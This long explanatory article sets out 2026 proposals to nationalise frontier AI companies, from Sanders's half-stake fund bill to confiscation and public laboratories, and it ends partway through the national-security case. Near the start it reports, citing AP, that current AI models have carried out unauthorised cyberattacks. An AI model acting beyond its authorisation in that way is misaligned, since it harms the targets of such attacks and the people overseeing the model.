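# Nationalising frontier AI: the proposals, the arguments and the political split

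## What nationalising frontier AI can mean, and how the idea reached Congress

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company, or a whole industry, into state ownership. Governments have nationalised railways, banks, oil fields and carmakers, sometimes without paying the former owners. France, for instance, confiscated Renault in 1945 because its owners had collaborated with the Nazi occupation. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Until 2026, mostly essayists discussed whether a state should own those companies. That year an American senator proposed that the public own half of each big AI company, the president spoke favourably of government stakes, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly discussed giving the government some of its shares.

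These proposals have less in common than you might expect from the shared word "nationalisation". The differences between the proposals are easier to see if you know who owns the companies now.

### The companies and their owners

A frontier AI company trains frontier models and sells access to them. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), current models solve complex, multi-step problems on their own, write internal code, and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The main American developers are OpenAI (led by Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and xAI (Elon Musk).

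Google and Meta build AI inside much larger listed companies, so a government that wanted only the AI would first have to separate it from a search or social media business. Musk's xAI poses a similar problem because it has merged with SpaceX, his rocket company (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). SpaceX sold shares to the public earlier in 2026.

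OpenAI is still private. It postponed its stock market listing and raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank also committed a combined $110 billion in February. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company and alone appoints the board. Its interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the Foundation's holding at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, though this year's fundraising has probably changed both figures.

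Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it. Its two large outside shareholders are Amazon, with about 14.7%, and Alphabet, the parent of its direct competitor Google, with about 13.7%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* estimated these stakes just before the final price came out.

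The same article lists GIC, which has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic. GIC is Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, meaning a state-owned investment fund that holds assets for the public, so a government already owns part of a frontier AI company. Few people would call that nationalisation, because GIC invested as any other fund might and Singapore does not run Anthropic.

### Seven forms of state involvement

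Proposals for "nationalising" AI range from outright seizure to arrangements similar to GIC's. The table separates the main forms by who would make the decisions and who would collect the money.

| Form | What the state does | Who decides | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | Acquires the whole company, with or without compensation | The government, through managers it appoints | The state, which also bears the losses |
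| Half stake with votes | Takes 50% of the voting shares | State and private owners jointly; either side can block the other | Half to the state, half to private owners |
| Minority stake | Takes less than half of the shares, with or without votes | Private owners and their managers; the state has at most a voice | The state gets its fraction, private owners the rest |
| Golden share | Holds a special share with a veto over named decisions | Managers, except where the state uses its veto | Almost entirely private owners |
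| Compelled production | Orders a private company to make certain things, or to serve the state first | The company, within the government's orders | Private owners, including payment for what the state orders |
| Centralised project | Directs a single effort that absorbs or replaces competing developers | The government | Depends on the design: companies may lose their business or stay on as paid contractors |
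| Public laboratory | Founds and funds its own developer and leaves the private ones alone | A public body for the laboratory; private owners for everything else | The state for the laboratory's income; private companies keep theirs |

Only a full takeover indisputably fits the older meaning of "nationalisation". Compelled production leaves ownership unchanged. The main American law for it is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. A public laboratory would also leave existing companies with their owners, though it would put the state into the same business.

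The forms also affect competition differently. If a fund took half of every big AI company, the companies would keep racing one another, and the fund would profit whichever won. A centralised project would end the race within the country, which is the main reason some supporters want one.

Some writers define nationalisation even more broadly. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts subsidies, export controls, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes as the way nationalisation begins, and concludes that on this definition it has already begun. Kalash is right that state influence is growing, but the definition would also cover most arms manufacturers and many farms. Soft nationalisation is a more precise name for this trend, meaning growing state control over private AI companies through contracts, security rules, supervision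 or small stakes, without a takeover.

### Votes and money in a company with 100 shares

A share can carry control rights, which give the holder a say in decisions, usually through votes, and income rights, which give a claim on profits or on the company's value. Most ordinary shares carry both, so people tend to speak of "owning" a percentage of a company as if it were one quantity.

Suppose a company has 100 shares, each with one vote and a hundredth of the profits, and pays out its entire $1,000 profit for the year. A government with 5 shares receives $50, but the other owners can outvote it 95 to 5 if they vote together. If the company removes the votes from the government's shares, little changes, and the government still receives its $50.

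With 50 shares, the government receives $500. It can block anything that needs a majority, but it cannot pass anything alone. One more share would add only $10 in income but would let it win every majority vote. The value of control therefore jumps around the halfway mark, while income rises by the same amount with each share.

By contrast, a golden share can give the government a veto without any income. Suppose the company creates a 101st share that pays nothing but lets the government veto a sale to foreign buyers. The government can then block that sale however the owners of the other 100 shares vote.

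How the state gets its shares determines who pays for them. If it buys 50 of the company's existing 100 shares, the treasury pays the people who sell them. If the company instead issues new shares to the government for free, it has to issue 100 for the government to hold half. The old owners then bear the cost, because the total income from their shares falls from $1,000 to $500.

Anthropic already separates financial rights from control rights. Its Class A and Class N shares have the same claim on the company's value, but only Class A shares carry votes. Three further classes exist only for control and have no financial value. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the two most important of these. A single Class F share, which the seven founders hold through a joint entity, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, leaving 49.9% for all the Class A shares together.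 A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the board.

A government that bought half of Anthropic's Class A shares would hold just under 25% of the general votes and could not choose most of the directors. Even buying all the Class A shares would not give it a majority of those votes. If the law somehow let it take over only the founders' share and the trust's share, it would control the general votes and most of the board but have no claim on profits. Ownership and control are also separate at OpenAI, though less sharply. On Pritchard's figures, Microsoft has a slightly larger stake than the Foundation but cannot appoint the board. A proposal for the state to own half of an AI company therefore needs to specify which shares the state would own and who would pick the directors.

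### From an essay in 2018 to a Senate bill

The idea took eight years to travel from a blog to the Senate.

- June 2018: The British technology investor Ian Hogarth, in *AI Nationalism*, listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly from the most common to the least. The last was "Nationalise key domestic AI companies."
- 2023: Charles Jennings argued in Politico that the state should nationalise AI in order to control it.
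- 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in a long essay that the US government would end up in charge of the most advanced AI development.
- February 2026: The Pentagon threatened Anthropic, which had refused to let it use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, as askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* recounts, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a federal court order of 27 August that found the designation to be unlawful retaliation.
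- June 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take 50% stakes in the big AI companies and announced a bill to put them in a sovereign wealth fund. Within days, a Reuters column reported, President Trump said of government stakes that "it almost becomes a partnership with the American public."
- July 2026: Kalash noted reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares.
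- September 2026: Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company and defence contractor Palantir, said that nationalisation might be needed, according to Mint's *Palantir’s Karp joins Altman, Amodei, Musk in calling for AI guardrails*.
- October 2026: The national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, urged the left to take the companies away from their owners.

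The American episode is part of a wider movement. The historian Nicholas Mulder, whom the Reuters column cites, identifies a fourth wave of nationalisations in a century, with governments taking half a trillion dollars in assets since 2020. The Trump administration took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, so a Republican government was already a shareholder in a technology company when Sanders wrote.

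Hogarth had expected something like this, though for a different reason. He thought that machine learning would unsettle relations between states by changing their economies, weapons and speed of scientific progress, and that governments would come to treat it as they had treated oil and nuclear technology. He predicted much more activity at the interventionist end of his list. He answered those who thought governments too slow with the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, which grew from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years. Later proposals for a centralised AI project use the same precedent. He also mentioned talk of the Chinese government taking 1% "special management shares" in its technology companies, an arrangement closely related to the golden share.

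Hogarth's main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale, and whether it could still buy the laboratory back and make it independent. By his account, neither main party was very interested. Conservative MPs brought up British Leyland, the carmaker that became a byword for failed state intervention, and Labour's leaders were thinking about railways. The worry was that a foreign company owned a British asset, whereas the American debate is about which Americans should control and profit from companies that are already American.

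Hogarth ultimately wanted AI to become a global public good under a nonprofit world organisation, somewhere between Wikipedia and the United Nations, rather than be owned by states. He called nationalism "a dangerous path", but thought a period of national rivalry would probably come first and that smaller countries would need strong AI companies of their own to have any influence during it.

The essay's figures have aged worst. Hogarth wrote that the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions on computing, so Canada or Singapore could in theory compete, and he wondered whether Google would sell DeepMind for $5 billion, $10 billion or $50 billion. Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 alone raised more than twice the highest of those amounts. Buying a leading company, or building a public laboratory to match one, now looks out of reach for most of the countries he had in mind.

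It is unclear what Congress will do with the idea. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Sanders has lately been pressing a different bill. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the bill would suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions. Such a ban would not require public shareholding, and it would probably lower the value of any shares the public held.

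### One word for several policies

When Ackerman's column called for nationalising the companies, he meant that the state should seize them and pay their owners nothing. Readers on Instagram thought he was proposing a bailout, and so at first did a friend who follows the industry closely. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) explains that one reader had pointed him to France's nationalisations of the 1980s, in which the state made huge payments to industry. Both readings of "nationalise" were reasonable, since a takeover with full compensation could well be a rescue at a moment when investors doubt the companies' prices. Ackerman's choice of the Defense Production Act to carry out his proposal complicates the meaning further, because that law is chiefly a means of directing private producers.

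Other writers use "nationalise" for much smaller measures. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) applies it to Republicans who favour government ownership stakes. Kalash, who defines nationalisation most broadly, would want any public stake to be passive, with its votes capped or suspended and no power over what the models produce. By Ackerman's standard, such a stake would not nationalise the companies.

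Opponents also blur the forms of nationalisation. In the free-market R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute's Adam Thierer treats demands for government to centrally manage a technology and demands for government to own it as a single recurring argument. That is reasonable for a full takeover or a centralised project. But a 5% holding without votes gives the government no control over management, so objections to it must rest on other grounds, such as the conflict of interest when a government regulates a company whose profits it shares.

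The same confusion appears in Italy, where the Five Star Movement called in September for "state-run artificial intelligence" to protect public institutions from the power of big technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the slogan confuses state management of AI with technological sovereignty, which means keeping data and security under national rules and which private Italian or European companies could also provide. The newspaper also disagrees with Mint's report that Karp called for nationalising the AI laboratories. It interprets him as accusing the laboratories of welcoming state involvement so that the state would absorb their legal liabilities, and it notes that his own book argues for partnership between government and the software industry.

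The claim this summer that Sanders and Trump agree came partly from Trump himself, who said that on economics the two of them "have things that aren't that far apart." They overlap on income rights, since both like the idea of the public receiving part of the profits from AI, but they have much less in common on control. Sanders wants half of each company and a public role in deciding how the technology develops. The talks between officials and AI companies that preceded Trump's remarks concerned shares the companies would give up voluntarily, with the returns going to public purposes and possibly to household dividends.

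In the company with 100 shares, Sanders's plan would give the public $500 a year and the power to block any decision that needs a majority. A stake of the size OpenAI reportedly discussed would give the public $50 a year and could not change the result of any vote on which the other owners agreed. Politicians can describe either as giving the public a share in AI, and a bill limited to non-voting shares might well attract support from both camps. If the shares carried votes, each side would have to say how it wants the government to use them.

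## The left's case for public ownership

Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article from early June, that the public should own shares in these companies because "A.I. is built on our collective intelligence", by which he means generations of books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations. The companies trained their models on this material mostly without asking or paying the people who made it, so he sees a public stake as returning something that was taken. He cites Sam Altman's remark that the models learned from humanity's "collective experience, knowledge". Sanders also wants the public's shares to carry votes so that the government can stop AI projects that would hurt people.

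Sanders's argument is weakest where it moves from contribution to ownership. A novelist whose book went into a training set may have a claim against the company, but an equal payment to every American would not settle it. Most of the people whose knowledge Sanders invokes live outside America and would get nothing. His argument works better if equal shares are treated as a rough substitute for paying each contributor. Nobody can trace what each of several hundred million people contributed, so a share for everyone may be as close as a government can get.

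Sanders's favourite precedents depend on the same premise. Norway and Alaska built public funds from oil money, but both governments already owned the oil, as critics at the libertarian Cato Institute object in Gioino (2026), *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*. To answer them, Sanders has to show that AI is a public resource too, which is the point in dispute.

He objects that "a handful of billionaires" will settle the future of AI with almost no democratic input, and others on the left share this complaint. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (not the senator) call the concentration of power, wealth and control among the technology's owners the most urgent risk that AI poses. Ackerman calls those owners "thoroughly untrustworthy".

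There is less agreement about taxing profits instead. Sanders stresses that his tax would fall on stock, which he considers far more valuable than profits. The natural reason for his choice is that a profits tax would come too late, though he doesn't say this himself. OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable when he introduced the bill, as Munis (2026) noted in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*. A profits tax would therefore have raised nothing from them, although their owners' shares were already very valuable. By the time the companies make a profit, the owners may have sold their shares, and they will have made most of the important decisions.

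But other taxes avoid that delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, and others have suggested taxing the text that models process. Even a loss-making company would have to pay either tax straight away. If the aim is only to collect money early, the government doesn't need shares, so the case for taking half of each company depends on the votes that come with them.

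### The Sanders bill, clause by clause

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026. The text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* frames the transfer of shares as an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity", a label that courts might reject if they saw a taking of private property. A company comes under the tax once its gross receipts from AI exceed $200 million a year, counting related companies together. Four kinds of business count as AI:

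- running AI data centres;
- making the chips, computers, networking equipment or storage that go into them;
- developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 computing operations to train;
- researching or making advanced robots.

That is many more companies than the article suggested. Sanders had named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) adds Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. A mid-sized maker of data-centre network switches could easily pass $200 million too.

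Under the proposed "50% tax on the stock", a company with 100 shares would have to give the government 100 newly issued shares, because the text requires the Treasury to hold 50% of all outstanding equity immediately after the tax is paid. Issuing only 50 would bring the total to 150 and leave the government with a third. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, an analysis by a think tank that opposes the plan, also arrives at 100 new shares.

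The company must issue the new shares class by class, in proportion to the existing ones, even if its charter provides otherwise. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to issue the government a second Class F share, matching the founders', and a second Class T share, matching the trust's. The government would then have half the votes on general matters and could deadlock with the trust over most of the directors. The bill therefore deals with a problem that buying ordinary shares would not solve.

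"One-time" is also a loose description. Whenever a company issues more shares, including shares for its staff, it must issue the same number to the government, so new issues never push the public stake below half. This makes selling shares expensive for the existing private owners. If a company worth $2 trillion, half of it public, sells $100 billion of new shares at a fair price, it is then worth $2.1 trillion, and the public's half rises from $1 trillion to $1.05 trillion. The new investors' shares are worth the $100 billion they paid, so the public's extra $50 billion comes from the earlier private owners. The transfer would have been about $58 billion on the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from its November share sales. AI companies raise money constantly, and they would presumably borrow instead where they could.

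If a company underpays, the bill calculates the penalty as though the rate were 60%. In the 100-share example, that means 150 new shares and a government majority. The penalty for filing no return is $1 million, a trivial sum for these companies.

A company with both AI and non-AI business must split them within 90 days, and the tax then falls only on the AI part. The two parts may not share directors, lend to each other or run joint ventures. This would be an enormous undertaking for Google or Amazon. AT&T had two years to carry out the break-up it agreed to in January 1982, and it knew where its local telephone business ended. Axios compares the line between AI and non-AI business to the line between online and offline business in 1998, which soon became impossible to draw.

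The wording may also reach further than Sanders intended. It bars an AI company from being "held by any entity" that does any other business. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so on a literal reading all three would have to sell. "Held" is undefined, however, and might mean only majority control.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its seven members from lists that congressional leaders supply, and the Senate would confirm them. Two would serve as chair and vice-chair, and the other five would represent labour, fund management, AI expertise, privacy, and public safety or national security. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

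It would do so mainly through company boards. Half of the votes is enough to block a shareholder resolution, but shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model or build a data centre. Managers make those decisions under the board's supervision. In his article, Sanders promised the government an equal number of directors. The bill is vaguer, requiring the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. At OpenAI, that number would depend on whether the nonprofit Foundation's power to appoint the board comes from its shares.

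Directors normally owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who can sue if a director sacrifices the business to an outside purpose. The bill's liability shield would protect the commission's directors when they pursue the five goals, even at the expense of the company's finances, and would protect the whole board when it acts on those goals. Without this clause, the rest of the scheme would be fragile, because private owners could sue a public director who voted to delay a profitable but dangerous model.

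Another clause works against the plan's purpose. To stop the fund from running a cartel, the commission may not use its votes in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. But Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. The obvious remedy is for the commission's directors to ask every company for the same delay, which the clause would probably forbid.

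The bill includes an anti-inversion rule. An inversion is a reorganisation that puts an American company under a foreign parent, usually to pay less tax. An AI company that did this would still count as American if its former shareholders owned more than half of the new parent. It would also count if the group remained under American management and kept at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income in the United States. Groups with substantial business in the new home country are exempt. The rule wouldn't obviously cover researchers who resigned and founded a new company in London or Abu Dhabi.

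In December 2026 all of this is still a proposal. Sanders introduced his bill, S. 4825, without any cosponsors, and the U.S. Senate sent it to committee the same day. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still showed it there in mid-August. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again. The incoming Democratic majorities make a hearing more likely, but neither is large enough to override a veto. Trump called for a sovereign wealth fund in an executive order in February 2025, but such an order cannot create one, as a Cato analyst points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

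### Where the $1,000 would come from

Bernie Sanders's best-known promise is a yearly payment to everyone in America. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the proposed fund would start at $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,029 each for some 340 million people.

The sum is right, but the payment would use up the entire 5%. Unless the fund grew, nothing would be left for the health care, education and housing that the bill also lists. And Congress would have to approve the money every year, because the bill only authorises the spending.

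Raising the cash is a bigger problem. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects it to come from dividends on the shares, and that he conceded many AI companies make no profit. Dividends go to every shareholder, so to pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would also have to pay their private owners $350 billion. That is $700 billion a year from an industry that is spending heavily on data centres and in which some of the best-known companies have been losing money.

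If the companies pay no dividends, the fund has a few ways to find the money, each with a drawback. The commission's directors could push for dividends anyway, but a loss-making company would be paying them with money that investors had put in to build AI. The fund could sell shares, but this would shrink the public's stake and its votes. Roll Call and Axios both describe sales as forbidden, but the wording only bars payouts that *require* a sale, which seems to leave the commission free to choose one. Congress could also borrow the money, but then the fund would have little to do with the payment.

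Sanders told Munis and other reporters that "we will see what happens", and that the public could not lose money because it would get the stock without buying it. That is a fair answer about losses, since the Treasury can't lose a purchase price it never paid, although it could lose tax revenue if the shares fell. His reply did not cover how to fund a cheque in a year without dividends.

Critics of the plan also assumed a much smaller fund. In the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* (2026), a columnist valued half of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. The gap seems to be mainly due to timing. The column appeared on 9 June, nine days before the bill's text, which added chips, data centres and robots. Of its seven companies, the column named only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That same month, Schneier and Sanders valued Nvidia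 at about $5 trillion, so half of Nvidia alone would equal the columnist's total.

The columnist expected the figure to rise once OpenAI and Anthropic had listed at more than $1 trillion each. But a half stake in two $1 trillion companies would add at most $1 trillion, so the wider definitions must explain most of the difference. Neither the senator's press release nor his summary of the bill lists the companies behind the $7 trillion, so nobody outside his office can check it properly.

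The table shows what each person would receive under both valuations, with either the 5% dividend Sanders assumes or a 1% dividend, which would still be generous for a fast-growing technology company.

| Value of the fund | Dividend rate | Paid to the fund each year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | 5% | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| $7 trillion | 1% | $70 billion | $206 |
| $2.5 trillion | 5% | $125 billion | $368 |
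| $2.5 trillion | 1% | $25 billion | $74 |

Even the figures in the first row depend on investors valuing the companies as highly after the government took half as they did before. The payment would also probably vary a lot from year to year. Alaska's dividend, which the bill cites as a model, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's fund holds many kinds of investment, while the proposed fund would hold only AI companies.

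### A government that profits from AI

Schneier and Sanders share the senator's aims but advised him against the fund. They expect ownership to change the government more than it changes the companies. If the fund's value doubles when Nvidia's does, its managers will want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible, and the government will be tempted to remove rules that limit those sales. They point to Norway, whose fund owns large stakes in oil companies and does not seem to have made them greener. They think this dependence has instead held Norway back from acting on the climate. They make the same complaint about American public pension funds, whose duty to earn returns takes priority over using their shares for the public good.

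They published this six days before the bill's text came out, and the text makes the pension comparison much weaker. A pension fund's trustees are legally obliged to look after the money. The commission would have four goals besides solvency, and its directors could put those first without fear of a lawsuit.

There would still be a political incentive against restraint, though. Suppose the commission's directors delay a risky model and the fund loses a tenth of its value. By the senator's figures, everyone's annual payment would drop by about $100. Voters would complain to members of Congress, who supply the lists from which the president nominates the next commissioners. The payment is the most popular part of the plan, but it gives every voter a reason to resent the restraint that the fund's votes are supposed to make possible.

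Schneier and Sanders would rather pursue the two aims separately, by taxing the companies to raise money and using public institutions to influence the technology. They conclude that AI billionaires are so open to public shareholding because they expect friendly policy in return. Altman's conduct only partly fits that suspicion. He asked to meet the senator and told him that the public should have equity in AI companies, but said he could not support 50%. An owner looking for a political ally would prefer a stake large enough to interest the government but too small to outvote him.

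### National laboratories, or confiscation

Ten weeks later, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposing that the government take over both companies if they collapse and turn them into public agencies.

They think a collapse is likely. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so the company has little time to earn the money back. The leading models are similar enough that customers can shop around, and open-source and Chinese developers, who are a few months behind, give comparable models away. On this view, the companies could produce something very useful and still be bad investments, as railways and airlines have often been.

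Schneier and Sanders would split what remains of the AI companies in two. The research and product teams would be overseen by Congress and become something like the national laboratories, the government-funded centres that work on nuclear physics and energy. The data centres would run like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payouts, and staff would move to civil service pay. The public would get open models, trained on properly licensed data and free of pressure from advertisers. A single public effort could also avoid the duplicate training runs that rival companies now carry out.

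Investors have so far backed these companies, as OpenAI's fundraising and Anthropic's listing in November show. This is consistent with the essay's forecast that the companies may well go public and make their investors rich before the bubble bursts. But the proposal applies only once the bubble bursts, and a forecast that fits both success and failure in the stock market is hard to test. Profits would be a better test than share prices. If both companies earned steady profits for a few years while cheaper rivals stayed close behind, the essay's economic argument would be wrong.

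The proposal would be hard to carry out even if the crash comes. The essay calls frontier AI a gap in the $200 billion research portfolio that Congress already oversees. The running costs of two frontier companies would take up a large part of that portfolio, and the people who make the companies worth saving could leave as soon as their pay fell. The senator's bill would also forbid the fund to rescue a failing AI company, so a Congress that had passed it would need separate money, and a new political argument, to do what Schneier and Sanders recommend.

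Ackerman sees no reason to wait for a crash before confiscating the companies. He considers it a matter of sovereignty, because a few private people hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction and no self-governing public can allow that. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and continues to work on AI, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

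Ackerman also cites a draft law that Anthropic supports, under which regulators could block a model that risked more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He unfairly presents this as Anthropic asking permission to kill up to 50 people at a time. A threshold for banning a product in advance doesn't permit every harm below it, just as the rules for grounding an aircraft type don't permit small crashes.

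Ackerman's main argument, which doesn't depend on that example, is that the owners forfeit their position whether their companies are building something that could destroy humanity or exaggerating its powers to inflate their shares. Outsiders can't see into the laboratories, so they can't tell which is true, and perhaps both are.

The two possibilities call for different remedies, and neither leads directly to state ownership. If the companies are a fraud, the government should prosecute the people responsible and has no reason to take over a worthless business. If the technology could kill everyone, government ownership doesn't make it safe, and the better response would be to stop the dangerous work. Sanders himself has moved in that direction with his newer bill to suspend advanced AI development. Confiscation makes most sense if AI is powerful and controllable, and the main danger is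 what its owners will do with it.

Ackerman's position is also closer to Sanders's than his language implies. Neither would pay for the shares, though Sanders would take half of each company and Ackerman would take all of it. Ackerman mentions that none of the books that inspired his column proposed nationalisation, and he wants "a resurgent American left" to become comfortable with the idea. Even if nobody adopts his proposal, the column may make a 50% stake sound moderate.

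### Building public AI beside private firms

The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal made the oldest and least disruptive of these proposals in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group. The paper came out two years before the Senate bill. They would leave the companies with their owners, but the government would build its own AI and regulate the private developers as it once regulated railways.

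Sitaraman and Pascal divide the AI industry into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. A public option would mean government data centres, a government cloud, public datasets organised for training, and a large permanent staff to build models. They emphasise the staff, arguing that decades of contracting out have left agencies dependent on expensive consultants, and that a government with its own engineers could also tell when a private supplier was overcharging.

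Sitaraman and Pascal worry most about the government depending on private companies. Elon Musk acknowledged withholding Starlink satellite service to prevent a Ukrainian attack, and they ask whether one person should be able to undercut American policy in a war. A government with its own models could use them if a supplier refused to serve it, raised its prices or failed. Even a system that only officials used would put some pressure on private companies, because the government could credibly threaten to stop buying from them.

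Sitaraman and Pascal base their proposed regulation on rules from the railway age. Congress once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, because a railway with its own mine would overcharge every other mine. Sitaraman and Pascal would similarly separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, require each to serve all customers on equal terms, and limit foreign ownership.

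The senator's bill would split AI from everything else but leave the AI side in one piece. A company that made chips, ran data centres and trained models could keep all three businesses, because all three count as AI. The Vanderbilt plan would separate them, so it deals more directly with the concern that a few companies control every stage of the industry.

Sitaraman and Pascal describe the public projects that existed in 2024 as useful but much too small. The National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, relied on donations from the companies it was meant to counterbalance. The Biden administration had requested $455 million for an AI programme at the Department of Energy, but Sitaraman and Pascal doubted that even this would cover its national security work. By comparison, OpenAI completed an $11 billion share sale this November as one part of a larger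 funding round.

Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities built on public supercomputers with licensed data, suggests what a modest budget can buy. Schneier and Sanders admire its transparency but admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the best American models. Such a model is useful for research and many government tasks, but it would give a defence ministry little leverage over a supplier whose product was far better. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes four approaches that governments have taken across nine countries: purchase from outside suppliers, networks of collaborators, close fusion of state and company, and a true public option.

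### Trusting the president with it

People on the left who distrust Donald Trump have an obvious reason to worry about the senator's plan. The president would nominate every member of the commission, which would sit inside his Treasury and consult his labour secretary about managing the fund. Within months of a law passing, his nominees could be voting half the shares of nearly every large AI company in America.

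The bill contains safeguards against this. The president must choose the seven commissioners from lists, four written by the Senate majority leader and three by the speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners may belong to one party. They serve five years, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They may not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving. Every quarter the commission must publish how it voted.

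How much the lists protect depends on which party controls Congress. Sanders's office describes them as bipartisan, but minority-party leaders write none of them. When he introduced the bill, Republicans led both chambers, so Trump would have picked from Republican lists and a Republican Senate would have confirmed his choices. The party limit would have barred registered Republicans from three seats, but sympathetic independents could have filled them. From January, Democrats will write the lists and control the confirmation votes, so the left will have less reason to fear a commission loyal to Trump for the next two years.

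The design still has gaps. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, provides no remedy if the president refuses to nominate someone within the 30 days allowed, and doesn't specify who votes the shares while the seats are empty. The first commissioners' terms would also run out at about the same time, so a president whose party held Congress that year could replace all seven. The protection against dismissal may be the weakest part. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and if it treated the commission the same way, the president could dismiss anyone who voted against his wishes.

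The more radical plans offer less protection against presidential control. Schneier and Sanders want Congress to supervise the new laboratories, but government agencies normally answer to the president, and their essay proposes no independent commission or fixed terms. Spreading the data centres among local and regional owners would help, since a president couldn't easily give orders to all of them. But a government agency would still produce the models, and the president would probably have chosen its head.

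Ackerman's plan is the most vulnerable because his chosen tool, the Defense Production Act, gives its powers to the president. If Trump followed the column's advice, he would gain control of the companies that Ackerman wants to take from oligarchs. The proposal makes sense only if the left has already won the White House, and even then a later election could give someone like Trump control of the companies.

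A public option limits the damage better than any of these. Sitaraman and Pascal expect Congress, the courts and the press to scrutinise public AI more closely than they do private companies, though that may be optimistic for an agency that does secret defence work. But a president who used a public laboratory for his own purposes would control only one developer among several. Its users could switch to another developer, its engineers could resign and join a competitor, and Congress could refuse to fund it the following year.

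## The national security case for a state-run AI project

Supporters of the national security case treat the most advanced AI as a weapon. Their argument would therefore apply even if everyone trusted its owners, whereas people on the left want to nationalise frontier AI largely because they distrust them. Those making the security case are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work, and with the superintelligence that might follow. They conclude that a centralised project should take over from the competing private developers.

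The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will decide which countries are militarily powerful.
2. Private companies cannot stop foreign states from stealing their models.
3. Companies that race one another will neglect safety.
4. The government must therefore take charge of development.

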